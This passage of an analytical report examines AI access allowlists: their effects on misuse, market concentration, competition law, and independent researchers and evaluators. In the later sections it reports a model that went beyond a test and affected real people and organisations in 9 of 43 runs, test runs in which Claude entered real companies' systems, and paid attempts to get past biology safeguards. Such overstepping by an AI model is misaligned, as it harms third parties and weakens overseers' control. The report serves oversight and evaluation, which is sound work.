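Besides excluding some attackers, a list lets an operator hold admitted users accountable. If one of the five malicious applicants who passed the check in the example uses the model to attack a shop, the developer has a record of the requests and a verified name to give the police. Hugging Face had no name to give when it reported its intruder. It learned who was responsible because OpenAI's staff noticed the unusual activity and OpenAI came forward. If someone had run the attack with an open-weight model on a private machine, there might have been no record of the requests.

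Some criminals won't apply if they have to show a passport. Suppose the identity check deters another 50 criminals, and 60% of them also find a substitute. The list now keeps the capability from 38 people, and the number of refusals for each of them falls from 278 to about 132. However, identity checks also deter honest people who value their privacy or don't have the right documents. If 2,000 of them stay away, the figure rises to about 184. An operator won't notice either group, since they never apply.

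The operator can also withdraw access, which partly makes up for mistakes at admission. OpenAI monitors its stronger tiers for misuse and has controls on individual accounts, so it can cut off a user who breaks the rules. If monitoring catches three of the five malicious users who were admitted before they do damage, the effective detection rate rises from 90% to 96% without refusing anyone else. But honest users can lose access too, as Anthropic's customers did in June when they lost two models within hours.

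None of these benefits requires refusing strangers. A developer could admit everyone who registers under a verified name, watch for misuse and remove offenders. That would probably be enough when harm builds up slowly or someone can undo it, but not if a user could do irreparable damage in the five hours an Astra model takes to get through a company's network, because the ban would come too late.

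## Barriers to entry and market concentration

An allowlist that prevents more harm than it causes can still leave fewer companies competing in a market. It can do this by imposing a fixed cost, making newcomers wait, denying them something their rivals receive, or letting established companies influence who qualifies.

### Four routes from a list to fewer firms

Suppose the requirements for staying on a list, such as a yearly security audit and a compliance officer, cost $200,000 a year whatever the company's size. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them. If the two engineers' start-up had grown to $2 million in revenue, it would spend 10%, enough to wipe out a 10% profit margin. The cost also limits how many companies a market can support. If no company can spend more than a tenth of its revenue on these requirements, each needs at least $2 million in revenue,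 so a $20 million market has room for at most ten companies.

The real burden of compliance is usually more even across companies, because a bigger company has more staff, customers and systems to check. In the Government Accountability Office's sample, the smallest banks spent at least about twice, rather than 500 times, the share that the largest did on compliance.

Delay can hurt a newcomer even if applying is free and the operator eventually approves the application. A start-up with $300,000 in savings that spends $50,000 a month can survive six months without income, and a three-month review uses up half of that. A company already on the list doesn't have to wait. Waiting also does more harm when the advantage of access is short-lived. If open-weight models catch up with a restricted model in five months, a three-month review takes away most of the benefit of being admitted.

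An allowlist can also deny a company a model that its competitors can use, and this worry underlies the "kingmaker" charge against Anthropic and OpenAI. How much this hurts the company depends on how good the best alternative is. If an open-weight model finds 95 flaws for every 100 that the restricted model finds, a refused security company can probably still compete, but customers will notice if it finds only 40.

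Influence over the criteria is harder to see. An operator deciding what to require will probably consult companies it already knows, and they will describe the precautions they already take. The resulting requirements may be sensible but happen to suit companies with a dedicated security team, even if no one acted in bad faith. Sometimes the influence is deliberate. The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) involved a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring that wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. The company and its allies recruited more than 200 people to join the association that wrote the code, and these new members helped vote the plastic pipes down.

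### Why a large firm might welcome the rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out by law, which no company can do by itself. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. He expected small groups with a lot at stake to prevail over large groups whose members each had little at stake. By that reasoning, companies already on an allowlist would have the advantage, because they know what they would lose if it opened up, while the people who would have been customers of a start-up that never gets going don't know they have lost anything.

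Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that costs it money. Suppose small firms can scan a shop's website for $100, and competition among them keeps the price at $100. A large firm can do it for $80, so it earns $20 per scan. A new allowlist then adds $1 per scan to the large firm's costs and $10 to the small firms' costs. If the price rises to $110, the large firm earns $29 per scan. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war, and its rivals don't have to go out of business. But the strategy works only if the price rises by more than the large firm's own costs and not too many customers stop buying. If other large firms set the price at $100.50, the large firm earns 50 cents less per scan than before.

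Both theories are easy to overuse, since nearly any rule with a fixed cost helps large companies. A rule's benefit to incumbents isn't evidence that they wrote it for that purpose. Anthropic's support for a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations fits the theory of raising rivals' costs rather poorly, because the company expects that threshold to burden it more than most of its competitors. The White House's secret framework is a mixed case, because the large laboratories that officials briefed are also the ones whose models face review.

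### A market that loses six firms

In a hypothetical market, four companies have shares of 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and six small ones have 5% each. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 900 + 400 + 100 + 100 + (6 × 25), or 1,650. If an allowlist shuts out the six small companies and their customers spread across the other four in proportion to size, the shares become about 42.9%, 28.6%, 14.3% and 14.3%, and the index rises to about 3,061.

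American agencies would object to a merger with this effect. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The increase here is about 1,411 points. The example would also exceed the thresholds in the 2010 guidelines, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) gives as an index above 2,500 and an increase above 200. A separate presumption applies when a merger gives one company more than 30% of a market and significantly increases concentration. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) traces it to a 1963 Supreme Court decision. But these presumptions apply only to mergers, and the example doesn't involve one, so they wouldn't apply however high the index goes.

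The figure of 3,061 depends heavily on where the customers go.

| What happens to the six small companies | Index |
|---|---|
| They keep their customers | 1,650 |
| They lose half their sales, which spread proportionally | 2,249 |
| They close, and the two 10% companies split their sales | 2,550 |
| They close, and their sales spread proportionally | 3,061 |
| They close, and the leader takes all their sales | 4,200 |

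The example also assumes that total sales don't change, that nobody new enters, and that none of the six can keep operating without being on the list. A security firm that Anthropic refuses can still sell services based on other models, so a real list may do much less damage than the example suggests. But the index can also understate the damage. Suppose that without a list, five new companies would have entered the original market and taken 2% each, lowering the index to about 1,357. With the list it stays at 1,650, so someone comparing the index before and after would see no change.

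### Web vendors after Europe's privacy law

The evidence is better for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave website owners a reason to behave like list operators, although it isn't an allowlist. Most sites use outside vendors for advertising, videos or visitor statistics, and owners now had to consider which ones they could trust with visitors' personal data.

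*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) covers more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Between late May and December 2018, the researchers' software opened each homepage up to 14 times and recorded which vendors the page contacted. Its connection made it look like a visitor in France. The first scan took place in the two days before the GDPR took effect.

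A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. The concentration index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

The direction of the change in these index values is more informative than their level. The values are far below the level that worries merger agencies, partly because a site can use many vendors at once. Google's advertising platform, for example, was on 78% of the sites but had only 14.5% of the links between sites and advertising vendors.

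The increase in concentration didn't depend on whether sites asked visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues conclude that website owners, not visitors, were responsible. Owners may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. If the second reason is right, an operator worried about false admissions could favour well-known companies without being asked. Size may not be the only advantage. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) predicts that companies with direct relationships with consumers will do better under the law than advertising firms without them.

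Most of the effect disappeared within months. By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and the overall index were back to about where they had started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) also reports that earlier research found a short-term fall in tracking followed by a rebound.

The rebound may have been a return to earlier growth, since sites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the law. But site owners may also have learned that they could ignore parts of the law, because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. An allowlist's effects are less likely to fade through weak enforcement, because it blocks unlisted actors automatically, without the need for fines.

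Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans. They had only one scan from before the deadline, so they trust their first-week figures more than the later ones. They counted websites rather than revenue and couldn't observe prices, so the study doesn't show that vendors charged more. Some small categories, such as customer-service chat tools, became less concentrated in the first week. But Johnson and colleagues note that Peukert and colleagues also found an increase in concentration, using separate data collected as if by an American visitor.

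### The apps that nobody launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered fell by 47.2%.

The missing apps included many that people would have wanted, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* puts the drop in successful new apps at more than 40%.

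Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers not knowing in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose 100 developers each have an idea that costs $10,000 to launch, and five of the ideas will earn $300,000 while the rest earn nothing. Nobody knows which five, so each idea has an expected revenue of $15,000 and is worth trying. If a new rule adds $6,000 to the cost of each launch, none is worth trying, and the five successes are lost along with the 95 failures. An allowlist with a costly application could deter start-ups in the same way, and its operator would never learn which successes it had prevented.

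Developers already know roughly what their existing apps earn, so they have reason to withdraw only the weaker ones. The fall in entry is therefore more worrying than the exits, even though a third of all apps were lost. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. Asked about the difficulties of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% mentioned extra costs. The survey reached only developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the problem.

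Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues also estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. This estimate is less certain than the counts because it depends on how the model represents demand and developers' costs. It also leaves out the value of users' privacy gains. Apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Because the law applied worldwide to anyone handling Europeans' data, it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison.

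The GDPR studies are mainly evidence about compliance costs. Any developer willing to bear those costs could stay in the Play Store, whereas a list operator can refuse a company that has met every requirement. In that respect, the studies may understate the harm a strict allowlist does to newcomers. But the GDPR applied to almost every business that handles Europeans' data, while a list like Project Glasswing's affects far fewer companies.

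### When a credential helps a newcomer

A cheap, reliable credential can lower barriers to entry. A shop that can't tell honest strangers from dishonest ones may admit only well-known companies, and a credential gives an unknown company a way in.

Suppose a shop gains $1 from each honest agent it admits and loses $50 to each harmful one. It will admit a group of unknown agents only if fewer than one in 51, or about 2%, are harmful. If 50 of 1,000 unknown agents are harmful (5%), the shop refuses them all. A test that 95% of honest agents pass and 90% of harmful ones fail could change this. If 60% of the honest agents and all the harmful ones take it, about 542 honest agents and 5 harmful ones pass. Only 0.9% of this group is harmful, so the shop admits them. A little-known developer could then pay for the test and, if its agent passed, compete with a famous one.

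The same test can hurt newcomers when most unknown agents are harmless. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 are harmful. Before the test exists, the shop admits everyone, because 1% is below its limit. After the test, about 564 honest agents have a credential, while 426 honest agents and 9 harmful ones don't. Among those without one, 2.07% are harmful, just over the limit. The shop now refuses 426 honest agents it used to admit, even though the test is voluntary. A credential therefore helps unknown companies most at sites that would otherwise refuse them, and it can become a new barrier at sites that already admitted them.

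Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market with this kind of uncertainty. AI agents bid for jobs on a platform that resembles a freelancing site. Nobody can observe an agent's skill, but everyone can see its reputation, which the platform calculates as

reputation = (*r* + *Wa*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

Here *r* adds up an agent's good performance and *s* its bad performance, with recent jobs counting for more. The average for the whole community is *a*, and *W* is the weight of that average. A newcomer has no record, so *r* and *s* are zero and its reputation equals *a*. If *a* is 0.6 and *W* is 1, one perfect job raises its reputation to 0.8. If *W* is 10, the same job raises it only to about 0.64. A platform can therefore use *W* to control how quickly a good newcomer stands out. An agent can also spend a round training instead of bidding.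 The platform then tests it and updates its reputation, so it can prove itself before anyone has hired it.

Reputation can also concentrate the market, since a highly rated AI agent can take many jobs at once, which a human freelancer can't. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every agent gets an equal amount and close to one when a single agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills with separate reputations. These figures come from a simulation with 100 agents that chose their actions at random, so they aren't predictions about a real market. They suggest that a general "trusted" label could favour a few leading agents more than separate credentials for separate tasks would. The engineers might never earn a general label, but they could become the best-rated option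 for checking checkout software.

### Operators, developers and customers

A list can affect concentration among the companies that run lists, the developers that make AI models and agents, and the businesses that use them. It might increase concentration in one of these markets and reduce it in another.

A large list operator's advantage in evidence can grow over time, because a better list attracts more websites, which supply more evidence. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to make most measurable work very cheap, so that profits move to whoever can check the results, prove where they came from or insure against mistakes. They also expect network effects in trust, meaning that a company becomes more useful to new customers as more people rely on its judgement. This prediction is theoretical, but something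 similar happened on a small scale after the GDPR. Use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled from a tiny base, and the concentration index for that category rose from 3,825 to 5,985 by the end of 2018.

The same data suggest caution about blaming AI allowlists for Cloudflare's position. In the website security category, which includes bot detection, Cloudflare was already the dominant vendor and the index stood at 8,926 before the GDPR took effect, years before anyone talked about signed agents. It is also unclear how to measure market share for bot lists. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) explains that researchers usually count users when a digital service is free, because revenue isn't a good guide. For a bot list, one could count websites, visits or approved bots, and each count could give a different market share.

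AI developers may become list operators too. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which people have AI assistants that deal directly with businesses' agents. A company with a popular assistant could create an "agentic walled garden" by limiting which agents the assistant will talk to. This could filter out fraudulent agents and make good ones easier to find. It could also let a few companies collect large profits from everyone who wants to reach their users, as app stores do now. The alternative is an open "web of agents", which would need common standards and some other way to establish trust. Rothschild and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has its own assistant, but they don't argue for the walled garden.

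*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that closed platforms will be hard to maintain. An AI agent can use a website's ordinary buttons and forms, so a platform can't keep other companies' software out for long by refusing to provide a connection for it. On a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. This is a good reason to doubt that website allowlists will hold permanently, although Amazon's blocking of Muse shows that a platform can still make access difficult, and Marro and Torr accept that legal problems remain. The argument is much weaker for models and chips, because an agent's ability to use websites doesn't let a customer run a restricted model if the developer has refused them access.

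Restricting a model reduces its developer's sales, so trusted access doesn't obviously strengthen the leading laboratories against one another. It may have a larger effect on competition among their customers. The example of the six excluded companies becomes more realistic if a few security vendors get a much better model months before the rest.

Critics of these lists mostly cite individual refusals, short head starts and market shares at a single date, all from 2025 and 2026. None of this evidence compares concentration before and after a list was introduced, so it can't establish whether AI allowlists have raised concentration in any of the three markets. A useful study might compare the later sales of security firms that Anthropic or OpenAI narrowly accepted with those of firms they narrowly rejected. Only the two laboratories have the records to identify these firms.

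### When refusing admission is unlawful

US competition law is more lenient when one company refuses to deal with someone than when competitors refuse together. A company acting alone breaks the law only if it has monopoly power, or is close to getting it, and uses the refusal to gain or protect that power. Even then, under *Verizon v. Trinko*, it usually has no duty to help a rival.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that ran three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets to its three areas, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales for no apparent reason except to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko*, the court described this case as at or near the limit of the law. A list operator would therefore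 be most at risk if it had admitted a competitor for years, then removed it without a believable security reason, even though doing so hurt the operator's own business. The engineers would have a very weak case because nobody had ever admitted them.

Competitors that run a list together face a stricter law on agreements, but excluding someone isn't automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a case about a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume harm only if the group had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. A joint list that most large websites relied on might meet that condition, and its operators would then have to defend their criteria.

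Rivals cooperating on an allowlist would have had little official US guidance in early 2026. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between rivals in December 2024 and sought public input on new ones in February 2026, with the FTC taking comments until 24 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026), the law generally bars rivals from working together except in certain circumstances, such as designing industry standards. A shared format for signing requests fits that exception more easily than a shared decision about whom to refuse.

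Competition law offers excluded companies hardly any help against a government list. It doesn't bind federal agencies, and it generally protects companies that lobby officials, even to exclude a rival. The steel-pipe maker in *Allied Tube* lost this protection because it had manipulated a private association's vote.

EU law also starts from a company's freedom to choose its customers, but it gives refused applicants more legal options. It forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that refusing would be an abuse only if access was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the owner had no objective justification. Few applicants can prove all of this. But in 2004 the European Commission forced Microsoft to disclose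 technical information to competitors. Marro and Torr point out that the newer Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones without anyone first proving an abuse.

A 2025 ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's display, more closely fits the case of an AI company that a platform has refused. Google had kept an app for finding and booking charging stations off the system. The Court of Justice held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use as well, refusing access can be unlawful even if access isn't indispensable. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company may still refuse if access would threaten the platform's security or is technically impossible. A dominant platform that admits some outside agents might therefore have to show that the one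 it refuses poses a real security problem, not just that it doesn't know the developer.

The applicant would still have to prove dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI could each point to the other as an alternative supplier. Cloudflare looks dominant if the market is defined as reverse proxies, but much less so if it is defined as all websites. Such cases are also slow. The charging company asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the court ruled, while a start-up with $300,000 in savings and no income would have run out of money in six months.

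## Independent researchers outside the list

Competition law offers little help to companies refused a place on the list and even less to researchers, because most researchers don't compete with anyone. Someone who wants to test a model's safeguards may have no employer to vouch for her and will bring the developer hardly any revenue. The list operator therefore has all its usual reasons to refuse an unknown applicant, and it may also prefer that nobody test the safeguards, because her most important result may embarrass the developer.

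### Four kinds of research

Security researchers look for flaws in other people's software, sometimes with the help of an AI model. The two engineers belong to this group, and the developers' cyber programmes mostly serve people like them. AI safety evaluators study the model itself. They may write prompts to get around its safeguards, which can look just like misuse in the developer's logs. Academics who crawl the web collect pages from many sites to study topics such as prices or false health claims. Archives such as the Internet Archive copy pages so that people can later see old versions of a site.

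Being refused access hurts these groups in different ways. A security researcher can often test a program on her own computer. An evaluator can do the same with an open-weight model, but she needs an account to study one that runs on a developer's servers. An academic can still publish a study of the sites that let her in, though it may be misleading. An archive that is refused now can't copy a page later if its owner has deleted it.

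### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In early 2024 most developers' terms of service forbade much of what evaluators do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check those suspensions. In the one case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without explanation.

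Some developers ran access programmes for researchers. Applicants had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and people without connections sometimes got no reply. This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers, which Longpre and colleagues admit are an imperfect sample.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its published rules. The researcher would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend the researcher's account for such work and would offer an appeal if it did. They wanted to end the "final and sole discretion" that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time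 over who had acted in good faith, because it let a company rule against someone who had just criticised its product.

Unlike an allowlist, a safe harbour protects anyone who behaves in a certain way, and a court can judge that conduct afterwards. Where a developer wanted researchers approved in advance, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and nonprofits approve them. Each institution would get its own access keys, choose its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for Meta's social media data. The two engineers would still have to find a sponsor, and a developer could keep control by accepting only a few institutions.

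The proposal covered models that the public could already use. It would have protected an evaluator's account but would not have given her access to a model like Mythos Preview.

Software security has standard forms and channels for reporting flaws, but a person who found a flaw in an AI model often had no obvious place to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security flaws, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. If the engineers found one that worked on three companies' models, they could report it once to the centre instead of finding three contacts and hoping that none of the companies threatened them.

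### What developers have offered since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. The company's Researcher Access Program has also offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, but the credits don't lift the models' safeguards or give a researcher any right to keep her account.

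Developers also pay outsiders to break their safeguards, sometimes under confidentiality agreements. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get past its biology safeguards on all ten of its test questions. It chose who could take part, and a confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy is defensible for instructions on making a pathogen, but the agreement also prevented participants from telling the public how easy the safeguards were to break.

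The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and not to retaliate against good-faith testing. The companies still decide which evaluators qualify, though they are supposed to publish their criteria.

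Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a few chosen evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started working inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so the evaluators would examine it on the public's behalf. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto from the company.

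Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It conceded that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have a conflict of interest even if someone else paid for the evaluations.

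### Claims that outsiders cannot test

When only chosen partners can use a model, everyone else has to rely on what those partners or the developer say about it. A developer might exaggerate a model's danger, which makes the product sound impressive and justifies the list, or exaggerate the strength of its safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a major advance as an example of the first problem, though AISI's tests in April gave the claim some independent support.

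A claim that safeguards work is hard to confirm, because testers can't show that nobody will ever find a way around them. The number and variety of testers therefore matter. Suppose each of six expert evaluators has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness, and each of a hundred outsiders has a 3% chance. If these chances are independent, at least one evaluator would find it 47% of the time, and at least one outsider would find it 95% of the time. The six evaluators would probably do worse, because colleagues tend to try the same things.

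Developers reply that wide access to a dangerous model is itself a risk, and that government institutes and contracted evaluators can do the testing instead. An accident at AISI supports the first point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the safeguards and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. If a hundred university groups each repeated all 43 runs under the same conditions, they might see about 900 such runs in total. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard, which should remove much of this danger, but all hundred groups would have to take the same precaution.

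The incident also supports the second half of the reply. AISI published its account on 4 August, although the facts reflected badly on both the institute and Anthropic's model.

Anthropic's own checks have been less reliable. In July it scanned about 141,000 records of earlier tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered these records in August while assembling material for METR, and might not have found the incident then if they hadn't had to prepare for an outsider.

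Anthropic also told Congress that incidents like these were best understood as the result of a technical misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

### METR's review of the risk report

METR's October 2026 review is a good test of whether an evaluator can stand in for the public. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of its report. The reviewers didn't test the models or have the access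 that METR's embedded team later received.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

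So the public version had given readers too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and an evaluator with access noticed. This is the strongest evidence in these reviews that a stand-in can be useful. However, readers can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR's judgement of them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and their conclusions didn't change during its checks. A vetoed review might leave no public trace, so the reviews published under such terms could be more favourable than the full set.

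METR got better terms for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which the company said it did to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't see much of the reasoning behind them.

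The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on this subject. The public one stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private one put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it wasn't false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

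In September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and METR isn't really independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building which also hosts some of them; an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

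METR's published work is evidence against the suspicion that these ties have made it timid. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The objection about staff is harder to answer. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Six people each reading 200 a day would need 21 years to get through the flagged records. Anthropic used Claude for the second scan, and outside evaluators would also have to rely on automated tools.

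Government evaluators don't depend on developers, but someone still has to check their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for funding. They could catch the NSA's mistakes without publishing the tests, though the public would still see only the result.

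### Crawlers for research and archives

When site owners block bots, they rarely think of the researchers who study the web. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common AI training datasets. They found that within about a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, one of those datasets, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. They warned that these restrictions affect academic and non-commercial users as well as AI companies.

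This happens partly because robots.txt rules identify bots by name, not by purpose. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes copies of web pages that both AI developers and academics use. A site owner who blocks Common Crawl's bot to keep her pages out of AI models also keeps them out of data that linguists could use in future studies.

Archives have the same difficulty. In August 2025, Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from copying most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns*, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the archive's bots. All but one of these sites also disallowed Common Crawl. About 87% of the 241 belonged to a single company, USA Today Co., so the count mostly reflects one owner's policy, though that policy affects the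 future record of many American towns.

The publishers' worry is reasonable, since blocking an AI company's crawler achieves little if the company can get the same articles from an archive. Libraries and museums also have to defend their own collections. Weinberg (2025) surveyed 43 institutions for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, and 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, which most of them blamed on AI bots.

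Refusals can also distort the research that remains possible. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 300 of 1,000 news sites publish articles written by AI, and that half of those 300 refuse a student's crawler, compared with a tenth of the other 700. She can read 150 sites that publish AI-written articles and 630 that don't. She would conclude that 19% of news sites publish them, when the true figure is 30%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

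European copyright law allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't override that right. But the right doesn't require site operators to serve crawlers they don't recognise.

### Vetting by a public authority

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the company being studied doesn't choose the researchers. The article applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover AI developers as such. It gives researchers two routes to data.

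| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts that anyone can see | Records of how a platform ranked posts |
| Who can qualify | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who handles the request | The platform | A national regulator |
| Duty to publish results free of charge | No | Yes |

Only the second route involves official vetting. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to keep the data secure. She must also show that she needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's response to one. She can apply through the regulator in her own country, but the regulator where the platform has its European base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that is the Irish regulator.

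Once the regulator has asked for the data, the platform has 15 days to request a change. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The regulator can also end a researcher's access if she stops meeting the conditions, but must hear her side first.

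Under METR's terms, Anthropic decided for itself which evidence was too sensitive to publish, whereas a platform that claims secrecy under Article 40 has to persuade a regulator before it can withhold data from a researcher. Both systems favour people with institutions behind them. The two engineers would fail the first condition for access to non-public data, however good their project was.

The scheme has been slow. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That same month, the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers access to public data, the simpler route. In December 2025 it issued the first penalty, fining the social network X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing that access. Regulators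 were evidently willing to act against a platform, but too late for a researcher who had needed the data to study an election years earlier.

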